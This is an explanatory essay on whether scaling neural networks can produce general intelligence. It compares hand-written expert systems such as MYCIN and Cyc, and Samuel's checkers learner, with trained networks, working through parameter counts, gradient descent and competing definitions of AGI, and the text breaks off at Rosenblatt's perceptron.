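# Hand-Written Rules, Learned Weights and Network Size: Does Adding Nodes Produce General Intelligence?

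## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks people do by thinking, such as diagnosing an illness, translating a sentence or playing chess. Researchers have given these programs knowledge in two main ways. In the decades after the field began in the 1950s, most researchers wrote the knowledge by hand as explicit if-then statements, and a program built this way is called a rule-based system. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls a widespread belief of that period that researchers would solve the problem of intelligence once they had turned human skills into formal rules and human knowledge into databases. He adds that AI textbooks often left out learning altogether until the mid-1980s. Today's leading systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks,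 which are large webs of simple computing elements. Engineers build the network, and a computer adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs fit a mass of examples.

Developers have made these networks much larger over the years, and the models have become more capable. Researchers disagree about whether further growth will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine as broadly capable as a person. One common sceptical argument holds that nothing essential has changed since the days of hand-written rules. In numbered form it runs:

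1. Early AI programs contained only the knowledge that programmers wrote into them.
2. Training writes the same kind of knowledge automatically, in the form of weights.
3. A larger network holds more of this knowledge, but the knowledge is no different in kind.

Conclusion: adding nodes will not produce general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from these premises only if no amount of such knowledge adds up to general intelligence, an assumption sceptics usually leave unstated. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as competence across enough tasks could accept every numbered premise and still reject the conclusion. The argument therefore depends heavily on what "node", "weight" and "general intelligence" mean.

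### Nodes, weights and training

A node takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and one more number, called the bias. It then applies a fixed formula, the activation function, to the sum. A common activation function outputs the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Each weight belongs to a connection between two nodes and determines how strongly the first node's output affects the second. Training sets the weights and biases, which together are called the network's parameters.

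Suppose a small network has to tell bacterial from viral infections. Its three inputs are a patient's temperature, pulse and white-cell count, and its two outputs are a score for each diagnosis. Between them is a hidden layer of four nodes. Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks* course notes explain that each hidden node connects to everything in the layer before it and works independently of the other nodes in its own layer. A lecturer at the University of British Columbia counts the nodes and parameters in a network of this shape as follows. The inputs compute nothing, so only the four hidden nodes and two output nodes count, making six. There are (3 × 4) + (4 × 2) = 20 weights. Each of the six nodes also has a bias, so the network has 26 parameters.

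With eight hidden nodes, the network has (3 × 8) + (8 × 2) = 40 weights and 10 biases, or 50 parameters. With *h* hidden nodes, it has 6*h* + 2 parameters. The count grows faster in networks with several hidden layers, because every node in one layer connects to every node in the next. Two adjoining layers of 1,000 nodes have a million weights between them, and two layers of 2,000 have four million.

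The four extra nodes add no knowledge by themselves. Their weights start at random values, and an untrained network with 50 parameters diagnoses no better than an untrained one with 26. Extra nodes increase the number of values that training can adjust, and what the network comes to "hold" depends on how training adjusts them.

Training is a search for the parameters that make the loss as small as possible. The loss is a number that measures error; the course notes *Neural Networks* (2023) describe it as the "cost" of errors. A single weight is enough to show the procedure. Take one node with one input, no bias and no activation function. The input *x* is 2, the correct answer *t* is 3, and the weight *w* starts at 0.5. The prediction is *w* × *x* = 1, which is too low by 2. With the squared error as the loss,

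L = (*w*·*x* − *t*)² = (1 − 3)² = 4.

The computer must next find which way to move the weight. It could do this by trial. Raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.501 lowers the loss from 4 to about 3.992, a slope of roughly −8. Calculus gives the slope directly as 2*x*(*w*·*x* − *t*) = 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8. Pons-Moll, in *Backpropagation and Neural Networks*, explains that trial nudges are slow and approximate but easy to program, while the formula is fast and exact but easy to get wrong, so programmers use the formula and check it with nudges. A negative slope means that a higher weight reduces the loss. The computer therefore moves the weight in the direction opposite to the slope, by a small fraction of the slope's size (here 0.05 times), and repeats.

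| Step | Weight | Prediction (target 3) | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.00 | −8.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.44 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 2.28 | 0.52 | −2.88 |
| 3 | 1.284 | 2.568 | 0.19 | −1.73 |

In the diagnostic network the computer does this for all 26 parameters at once, averaging over many patients. An algorithm called backpropagation makes this practical by working backwards from the outputs and finding every slope in a single pass. People choose the examples, the loss and the number of nodes, and the computer calculates the weights, including the value 1.284.

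Language models go through the same procedure with a different loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Developers often convert the average loss into perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among. thezvi reports in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, that OpenAI has shared how the perplexity of its pre-training (the first training stage, on general text) improved over time and has called on other developers to do the same.

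### Four meanings of "bigger"

The sceptical argument is about adding nodes, but people who say that models improve as they get "bigger" may mean any of four changes, each of which can be made to the diagnostic network without the others.

- **More parameters.** Eight hidden nodes replace four, and 26 parameters become 50.
- **More data.** The network trains on the records of 10,000 patients instead of 1,000.
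- **Longer training.** The computer goes over the same records more times. In the table above, extra steps alone brought the loss from 4 to 0.19.
- **More computation per answer.** Training is over and the weights are fixed, but the system does more work on each question. The small diagnostic network cannot do this, since it performs the same 20 multiplications for every patient. A language model can, by writing out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought).

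Only the change in parameters adds nodes. The extra work per answer is the easiest change to overlook, because the model stays the same. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a nonprofit's public ranking of AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, a model's score typically rises with reasoning time and then levels off. The software around a model also affects its score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high after engineers made two changes that added no nodes, letting it retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

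General statements about scaling often don't separate these changes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On that formula, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, but "resources" covers all four changes, so the formula could be true even if extra nodes contributed little. The Notes from the Circus essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes Altman's sentence to attack its underlying assumption that intelligence lies on a single scale with equal steps. If intelligence is not a quantity, extrapolating a trend line cannot show that AGI is near, and the sceptic's picture of a network that merely holds "more" is also too simple.

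### What counts as general intelligence

AGI was once a term used in technical papers, and its meaning "has slipped", Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Current definitions fall into three broad groups.

Economic definitions of AGI judge a system by the work it can do. OpenAI's Charter, which sets out its mission, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't specify how a system must acquire its ability. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 essay on a new model from Anthropic, uses a narrower definition. It asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and answers "almost". Critics say economic value and intelligence are different things. *ARC-AGI Series*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the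 leaderboard, calls the automation of valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

A second approach borrows from the testing of human minds. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of an "AGI score".

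| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

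The rows matter more for the sceptical argument than the totals. General knowledge accounts for only one of the 30 points that separate the two models, while reasoning on new problems accounts for seven. The test designers chose those problems because stored habits are not enough to solve them, so the result counts against the view that newer models differ only in how much they have stored. It is weak evidence about the effect of adding nodes, though, because GPT-5 also handles images and sound and can spend longer on an answer. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on human graders who may disagree, use examples in English, and admit that giving each ability equal weight is one choice among many. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which the table does not cover.

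The total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) defines general intelligence as adequate ability in every domain at once, so it combines the scores differently. If one multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root instead of adding them, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to zero because it scored zero in one domain.

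### How priors and data can buy skill

Chollet, who was at Google when his paper appeared, rejects the idea behind both of these families, that good performance on enough tasks amounts to intelligence. He equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how efficiently a system learns new skills across some range of tasks. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge (priors) and get the same amount of practice (experience) on tasks they did not know about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. He does not claim that this is the "one true" definition. ARC Prize has turned his definition into a threshold for AGI, which it defines as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

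The definition rests on an observation about chess. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could have learned many other things in the same way, so the skill is good evidence of intelligence. A machine may have acquired the same skill in a way that doesn't let it learn anything else. Chollet describes two ways this can happen. Programmers can supply unlimited priors, as when an engineer writes a chatbot with an if-then answer for every expected question. The intelligence in that case is the engineer's, and the program has none. Programmers can also supply unlimited training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores an action for each situation it has met and, in a new situation, returns the action stored for the nearest one. Given enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game. Adding entries doesn't improve its generalization, meaning how well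 it copes with cases outside its data, because that depends on its fixed measure of nearness.

In both cases the developer has, in Chollet's word, "bought" the skill. His real-world evidence is OpenAI Five, a network that trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the video game Dota 2. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public being able to play against it, non-champions found strategies that beat it reliably.

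Chollet's argument is the best support for the sceptical view, since it treats hand-written rules and learned weights as two ways of hiding weak generalization. But it doesn't establish the sceptic's conclusion. Chollet writes that extra priors or data *can* raise skill without improving generalization, and that a learning machine may well be intelligent. Adding nodes gives a network neither priors about a task nor experience of it. A lookup table with more entries still uses the same measure of nearness, but a network with more nodes can represent different functions of its inputs, and what it treats as similar may change as well. The sceptic still has to show by experiment that larger networks generalize no better than smaller ones trained in the same way.

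Chollet also gave his definition a mathematical form, which has held up less well. He measures how hard a task is to generalize to by a ratio of program lengths. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that solves the task when it can start from the best training-time solution, and the denominator is the length of the shortest that solves it from scratch. A ratio near 0 means that the training-time solution supplies almost everything the task needs. Gurevich, a logician who admires Chollet's paper, points out in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that these lengths depend on the programming language. Lengths of 1 and 100 give a ratio of 0.01, but in a language that makes both programs a million units longer, the ratio is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. There is also no general method for computing the lengths. Gurevich thinks the informal idea survives these problems, though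 he doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

### Why the answer depends on the definition

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4 has general intelligence. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Bubeck and colleagues argued in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that the model had a form of it because it solved new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Hendrycks and colleagues scored the same model at 27%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how people judge AGI claims, finds that the systems tested in 2025 fall short of the standard of a well-educated adult because it requires parity across the whole profile of abilities.

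People disagree about the newest models in the same way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, while Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). The model had just achieved a record score on ARC Prize's puzzles, which test learning in unfamiliar surroundings, but ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (TNW, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

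On the economic definition, the sceptic's premises could all be true and the conclusion false. An employer who needs a contract drafted does not care whether the drafting skill is stored knowledge, so a network that stored enough of it, and could act on it without supervision, would qualify. The ability-based definition supports the sceptic's conclusion, but for a different reason from the one the argument gives. It includes long-term memory storage, which requires a system to keep learning after its release, and adding nodes does not make that possible while the weights stay frozen. Developers compensate with longer inputs and external search, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". Chollet's definition leaves the question open. In 2019 he judged that the deep learning systems of the day generalized only locally, much like his lookup table, but he allowed that later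 methods derived from them might do better. He wrote that high scores on familiar tasks could not show this, and that researchers would have to measure how much prior knowledge and data a system needs to learn something new.

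## How did early programs hold what their makers knew?

The sceptical argument starts from the premise that early AI programs contained only the knowledge programmers wrote into them. This description best fits expert systems, which are rule-based programs that hold a specialist's knowledge, such as a doctor's or a chemist's. Universities and companies built many of them in the 1970s and 1980s.

An expert system has two main parts. Its knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules about one subject. Its inference engine applies the rules to the facts but contains no knowledge of the subject, so programmers could replace rules about infections with rules about mineral deposits without changing the engine.

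The inference engine works by linking rules into chains. Suppose the knowledge base holds these two rules:

- If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then the patient may have meningitis.
- If the patient may have meningitis, then the patient needs a spinal-fluid test.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. Given a fever and a stiff neck, the engine adds "may have meningitis" to its list of facts, and that new fact triggers the rule that the patient needs the test. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether the patient needs the test. The engine finds a rule that would answer it, turns the rule's condition into a new question, and repeats this until it reaches something it can look up or ask the user about. When a user asks for its reasons, the system can list the rules it used, since every conclusion comes from a rule.

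### A rule from MYCIN

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford began in 1972, used backward chaining to diagnose and treat meningitis and infections of the blood. In plain English, one of its rules runs:

If the organism is gram-positive (a result of a standard staining test), and it is round, and it grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that an expert attaches to a rule. It measures how much the evidence should change a person's belief in the conclusion, not the probability that the conclusion is true (Heckerman, 2016, *The Certainty-Factor Model*). Positive numbers raise the belief and negative ones lower it.

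When a rule has several conditions, the engine uses the least certain of them. If the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 certain about the chains, the rule supports streptococcus to the degree 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. When two rules support the same conclusion, the engine combines their certainty factors. For factors of 0.6 and 0.4, the calculation is

CF = CF₁ + CF₂ × (1 − CF₁) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76.

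The first rule's 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4 below complete certainty, and the second rule closes 40% of that gap, bringing the total to 0.76. The order of the rules makes no difference, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 gives the same total. A third rule with a factor of 0.4 would raise the total to about 0.86, and no number of such rules could raise it above 1.

MYCIN's designers first tried to treat these numbers as probabilities and combine them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the MYCIN experiments, records that they gradually gave up a purely probabilistic reading. Heckerman later proved that the combining formula follows from Bayes' rule under the strong assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once one knows whether the hypothesis is true. Medical evidence often doesn't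 meet this condition. Let λ be how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For evidence in favour, Heckerman sets CF = (λ − 1)/λ, so a factor of 0.6 corresponds to λ = 2.5 and a factor of 0.4 to λ = 1.67. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios to give 4.17, which corresponds to a combined factor of (4.17 − 1)/4.17 = 0.76.

### How MYCIN compared with specialists

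*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a blinded test first published in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases, without changing the program. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford infectious disease faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, who could consult any book and take as long as they liked. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

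Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, which the researchers had put in a standard format and random order. The judges did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. They marked a prescription acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where a majority of judges accepted it (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable microbe |
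|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest score, compared with a faculty average of 55.5%, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test showed that the prescribers differed overall, but did not establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialists. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. Still, the study shows that a few hundred hand-written rules could match specialists on a narrow and difficult task.

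MYCIN's rules came from infectious disease specialists, published case reports and hundreds of patient records. Yu and colleagues think the program did well partly because its rules covered meningitis more completely than most physicians' knowledge did, and because they included rare diseases that a physician might forget. The premise holds for MYCIN's contents because people supplied all of them, though no single doctor may have known everything in the program.

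### Power from knowledge

Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford project from which MYCIN grew, argued from programs like this one that a program's power comes more from the knowledge it holds than from its method of inference. Earlier researchers had hoped instead for a general reasoning method that would work on almost any problem. Feigenbaum's evidence was less clear-cut than his claim, because his group's earlier program DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules, also relied heavily on search. Newell, one of the founders of AI research, described a search through possible molecules as the heart of DENDRAL and contrasted it with MYCIN, which he called purely rule-based.

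If Feigenbaum was right, the way to improve a program was to add rules. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation did this for years with XCON, an expert system that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote to check customers' orders. XCON added any missing parts to an order and worked out how the components should fit together in their cabinets. It had fewer than a thousand rules when Digital began using it around 1980, and several thousand within a few years. Each new disk drive or processor needed its own rules and could make existing rules wrong, so Digital had to employ people to revise the rules for as long as it used the program. The added rules let XCON configure more kinds of computer, but did not enable it to do any other task.

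### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum also coined the term "knowledge engineering". *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the MYCIN researchers' own account, explains it as mapping an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base. The work proved slow. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named two bottlenecks in building large programs: the labour of acquiring knowledge, and brittleness, a program's tendency to fail on problems its builders had not foreseen.

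Part of the difficulty is that experts don't hold their knowledge as rules. Heckerman points out that physicians find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly a symptom points to a disease. The first is a fairly stable property of the disease, while the second also depends on how common that disease is and how common the other diseases that could explain the symptom are. MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease, so its builders had to ask experts for the number that was harder to estimate.

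Rules also interact. In Heckerman's example of a burglar alarm, one rule is that if the alarm has sounded, there has been a burglary, with a certainty factor of 0.99. Two neighbours phone to say they can hear the alarm, and their calls carry factors of 0.5 and 0.9. Together they support "the alarm has sounded" at 0.95 and therefore "there has been a burglary" at 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The report raises the system's confidence that the alarm has sounded, which in turn raises its confidence that there has been a burglary. That confidence should fall instead, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

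Mr. Holmes could add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, but that rule would lower the chance of a burglary even on days when nobody had heard an alarm. To be right in every case, he needs a separate rule for each combination of observations, which means eight rules for three yes-or-no observations and 1,024 for ten. Overlapping evidence causes similar errors. Three news reports of a disaster, each with a factor of 0.6, would combine to 0.94 even if all three had copied the same source.

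Heckerman's remedy was the belief network, a diagram that records which facts depend directly on which others, so that a program can calculate the indirect effects. This fixes the arithmetic, but people still have to supply the knowledge, and the programs are still brittle. Lenat and colleagues quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote in 1983 that expert systems are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognize their own limits. Lenat and colleagues argued that people fall back on more general knowledge when their specialist knowledge fails, and that expert systems had no such knowledge to use.

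### Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense

Douglas Lenat set out to write down the general knowledge as well. He began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas, and it later became the basis of his company, Cycorp. Researchers were already trying to get round the bottleneck with programs that induced rules from examples, but Lenat thought such programs needed a large stock of knowledge before they could learn much. Lenat (1995) illustrates why in *CYC* with the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." The grammar doesn't settle who "they" are, but readers know it means the police, and that it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated".

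Cyc's rules include facts that no textbook states, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Lenat and colleagues found such knowledge by studying what encyclopedia articles leave out. To follow a short article on coke, the fuel, a reader needs to know that people run an industrial process because the products are worth more than the materials.

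Lenat and colleagues planned in 1985 for the project to take about a decade. A one-volume encyclopedia has around 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and they expected one person to encode a paragraph a day, or about 150 person-years in total. They also expected the work to get easier. An article required dozens of new common-sense entries in 1985, but they guessed that after the first few thousand articles, they would need only about one new entry for every ten articles.

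By 1995 the Cyc team had spent about 100 person-years and entered roughly a million general rules. It had also abandoned certainty factors for most purposes. Lenat explains that nobody knew whether a rule's certainty should be 0.99982 or some nearby number, and that the scheme became unmanageable once dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead treats a rule as true by default, records which rules are likelier than others, and weighs the arguments for and against an answer.

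Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how Cyc can infer whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Its rules include the following: a daughter is one of her parent's children, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and happy people smile. The engine assumes that the person is *not* smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction, which is an argument that the person is smiling. Because each rule has exceptions, the argument is strong but not a proof.

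Chains like this are easy to follow but slow to find among millions of rules. Cyc had a general theorem prover, a procedure that could in principle work on any question, but Lenat reports that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. The team turned it off around 2013. Cyc gets its speed from more than 1,100 specialized reasoners that people designed for particular kinds of problem, such as quadratic equations or chains of location ("Is Austin in the Milky Way?"). In Cyc, people had to write much of the reasoning skill by hand too, which goes further than Feigenbaum's own point.

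By 2023 the project had taken about 2,000 person-years. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* puts the rule count at 25 million, and Liu's critical essay *Cyc* puts it at 30 million. That is 12,500 to 15,000 rules per person-year, compared with about 10,000 in 1995. The comparison is rough, because the labour includes programming and because the team preferred a few general rules to many specific ones. Still, it shows little of the acceleration that the 1985 plan predicted.

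Lenat and Marcus's main defense of Cyc is that people can check its reasoning. Cyc can list every step behind an answer and where each rule came from, which language models at the time could not do. Lenat and Marcus cite errors such as a chatbot saying that Romeo killed himself and then being unable to say whether he died. These errors come from 2023 models, so they are poor evidence about current ones. They concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that it understands ordinary language much less well than a chatbot does, and that it is often too slow. They propose combining the two, so that Cyc checks a language model's claims and the model drafts new rules for Cyc.

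Cyc did find paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, on a system that finds suitable patients for clinical studies and explains its choices. Liu concludes that the project never reached "intellectual maturity" in forty years and at a cost of $200 million, and that there is no evidence it produced general intelligence. The evidence is lacking partly because Cycorp kept the system closed and did not enter it in public benchmarks. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a paper sympathetic to hand-written common sense, suggests that this secrecy may explain Cyc's lukewarm reception among other researchers. The field still has the long-standing goal of building a comprehensive knowledge resource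 like the one Cyc promised, according to Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025).

Cyc is the sceptic's best available evidence that accumulating stored knowledge does not produce general intelligence. Its rule base grew at least twenty-fold after 1995 without any published sign that the system had become different in kind. But people wrote Cyc's rules, so this evidence applies to neural networks only if training produces the same sort of knowledge.

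### A proof that the programmers did not write

In 1955 and 1956, before any expert system existed, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program is a counterexample to the premise that early programs contained only what programmers wrote into them.

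The programmers gave the program the axioms, a few rules for deriving one formula from another, and some heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try first. The program worked backwards from the theorem to be proved. To prove "if *p* then *r*", for example, it could look for a known theorem of the form "if *p* then *q*" and then try to prove "if *q* then *r*". If that failed, it tried another route. The heuristics mattered because listing every possible proof in order of length would have taken far too long.

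The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was shorter than the one Whitehead and Russell had published. Newell, Simon and Shaw did not know this proof and had not written it into the program.

A defender of the premise can reply that the proof was already implicit in the axioms and the program merely drew it out. This is true, but by that standard mathematicians discover nothing either, because their theorems also follow from their axioms. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, but someone can learn the rules without knowing those moves. The premise is correct about what programmers put into these systems, but wrong if it means that nothing could come out that the programmers had not known. Cyc is a larger example. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning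 from its rules could yield tens of billions of new conclusions. For instance, Cyc can work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, although nobody entered that fact.

Lenat had run into the limits of search before he started Cyc. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. It combined and varied the concepts, kept the ones its heuristics rated as interesting, and arrived at the natural numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). The achievement is hard to assess because Lenat watched the program and named its discoveries himself, and because critics found his published description too vague to reproduce. Lenat reported that after its early successes the program turned to trivial arithmetic, and that when he added heuristics by hand it made a few more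 discoveries and stalled again. He concluded that a program needs much more knowledge to keep discovering things, and this was one of his reasons for building Cyc.

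## What changed when weights were learned instead of rules written?

Lenat wanted people to write down more of the knowledge that computers lacked. Other researchers wanted computers to learn from practice or from examples, and several recommended this as a way to save labour. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, was an early advocate. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he complained that programmers had to spell out every method in exact detail, which took a great deal of time and money. He hoped that programs able to learn from experience would remove much of that work.

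According to the second premise of the sceptical argument, this hope fully describes machine learning, and training only automates the writing of knowledge that people used to write. One can test the premise by tracing what programmers did and what training had to supply at each step from Samuel's program to a present-day language model.

### Samuel's checkers player

Samuel's program chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and scoring the positions it could reach. The score of a position was

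S = P + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆.

P measured the program's advantage in pieces. Each term *t* compared the two sides on one board feature, such as how many squares a side could move to or how many of its pieces were in the centre. Each weight *w* (Samuel called it a coefficient) set how much that feature counted, and its sign set whether the feature was good or bad.

Samuel drew up the list of 38 features for his checkers program himself. The program used 16 at a time and held the other 22 in reserve. Some came loosely from checkers lore, and he found others more or less by accident. Experts seemed to use further ideas that he could not define well enough to program. He didn't know how much weight each feature should have, or even whether some weights should be positive or negative, so he had the program work that out.

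Nobody marked the program's moves as good or bad, so it had to find its errors by comparing its own scores at different times:

1. Before moving, it scored the current position and saved the value of every term.
2. After its move and the opponent's reply, it looked ahead from the new position, assuming that each side would choose its best moves, and took the score at the end of that line of play.
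3. It subtracted the saved score from the new one. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the first score had been too low, so the terms that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight and the terms against it deserved less.

The program did not change the weights directly. For each term it kept a correlation C, a running average of how well the term's sign had matched the sign of delta. Let *s* be +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and let N be a rough count of the moves so far, which Samuel capped at 256. Then

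C(new) = C(old) + (*s* − C(old)) / N.

If a term's correlation C is 0.40 and N is 32, a match raises C to 0.40 + 0.60/32 = 0.419, and a mismatch lowers it to 0.40 − 1.40/32 = 0.356. The program then set each weight to a power of two that rose with C. After 42 games, the leading term had a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of 2¹⁸, while a term with a correlation of 0.19 had a weight of 2⁸, about a thousandth as large. When a correlation turned negative, the program reversed the term's sign. When a term came last too often, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and brought in the term at the top.

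A program that corrects its scores only against its own later scores can learn a useless measure. Samuel points out that it might end up counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes, so that delta, the difference between the scores, would always be zero. He prevented this by fixing P, the term for piece advantage, so he set the goal and the program learned how to reach it. If he had reversed the sign of P, the same procedure would have taught the program to play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

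Samuel's checkers program began with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all equally weighted, and played its first seven games extremely poorly. After 28 games its opponents rated it a better-than-average player. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in eight or ten hours of machine time, though this was a modest standard, since he later admitted that he was not a very good player. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he records that the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail and drew one hurried game across the board. The program had learned quickly and then levelled off, which Samuel blamed on his list of features. He had consulted some of the best players in the world to improve the list, but they could not explain their knowledge in terms he could program. He had made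 no progress on getting the program to invent its own features.

Samuel also built a version that learned by rote. It stored positions from past games with their scores, eventually about 53,000, and looked them up when they recurred. It played openings and endings well but improved little in the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to improve there. The version with adjustable weights played the middle game well but the opening poorly, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner. Its memory use stayed fixed however long it played.

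Only the first version stored anything like a record, though the sceptic's phrase "stored knowledge" covers both. The second had a formula that applied to positions that had not come up before. Samuel and the mathematician Norbert Wiener later disagreed about whether such a program could have any originality. It is clearer that Samuel chose which features of the game the program could use and what counted as winning, and that practice determined the rest.

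### A machine with no list of features

In 1959, Samuel knew of a more ambitious approach than his own, which started with a randomly connected network and trained it by reward and punishment. He expected this to lead to general-purpose learning machines, whereas his own method needed new programming for each application. But he thought practical devices were a long way off because the networks engineers could build were much smaller than those of animals.

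The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was working on such a network. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a machine with a grid of light-sensitive points. Each node in the next layer receives signals from points chosen at random and fires if their total reaches a threshold, and these nodes feed the nodes that give the machine's response. The random wiring replaced Samuel's list. Nobody designed the features, but training did not improve them either, because it changed only how strongly each node counted towards a response.

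Rosenblatt (1962) called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and left it to inventors to use his principles in practical machines, so saving programmers' time was not his aim. He thought experience leaves only new or stronger connections in the brain, which amount to "a preference for a particular response". He rejected the view that the brain stores coded copies of what it has seen, from which someone who knew the code could reconstruct the originals.

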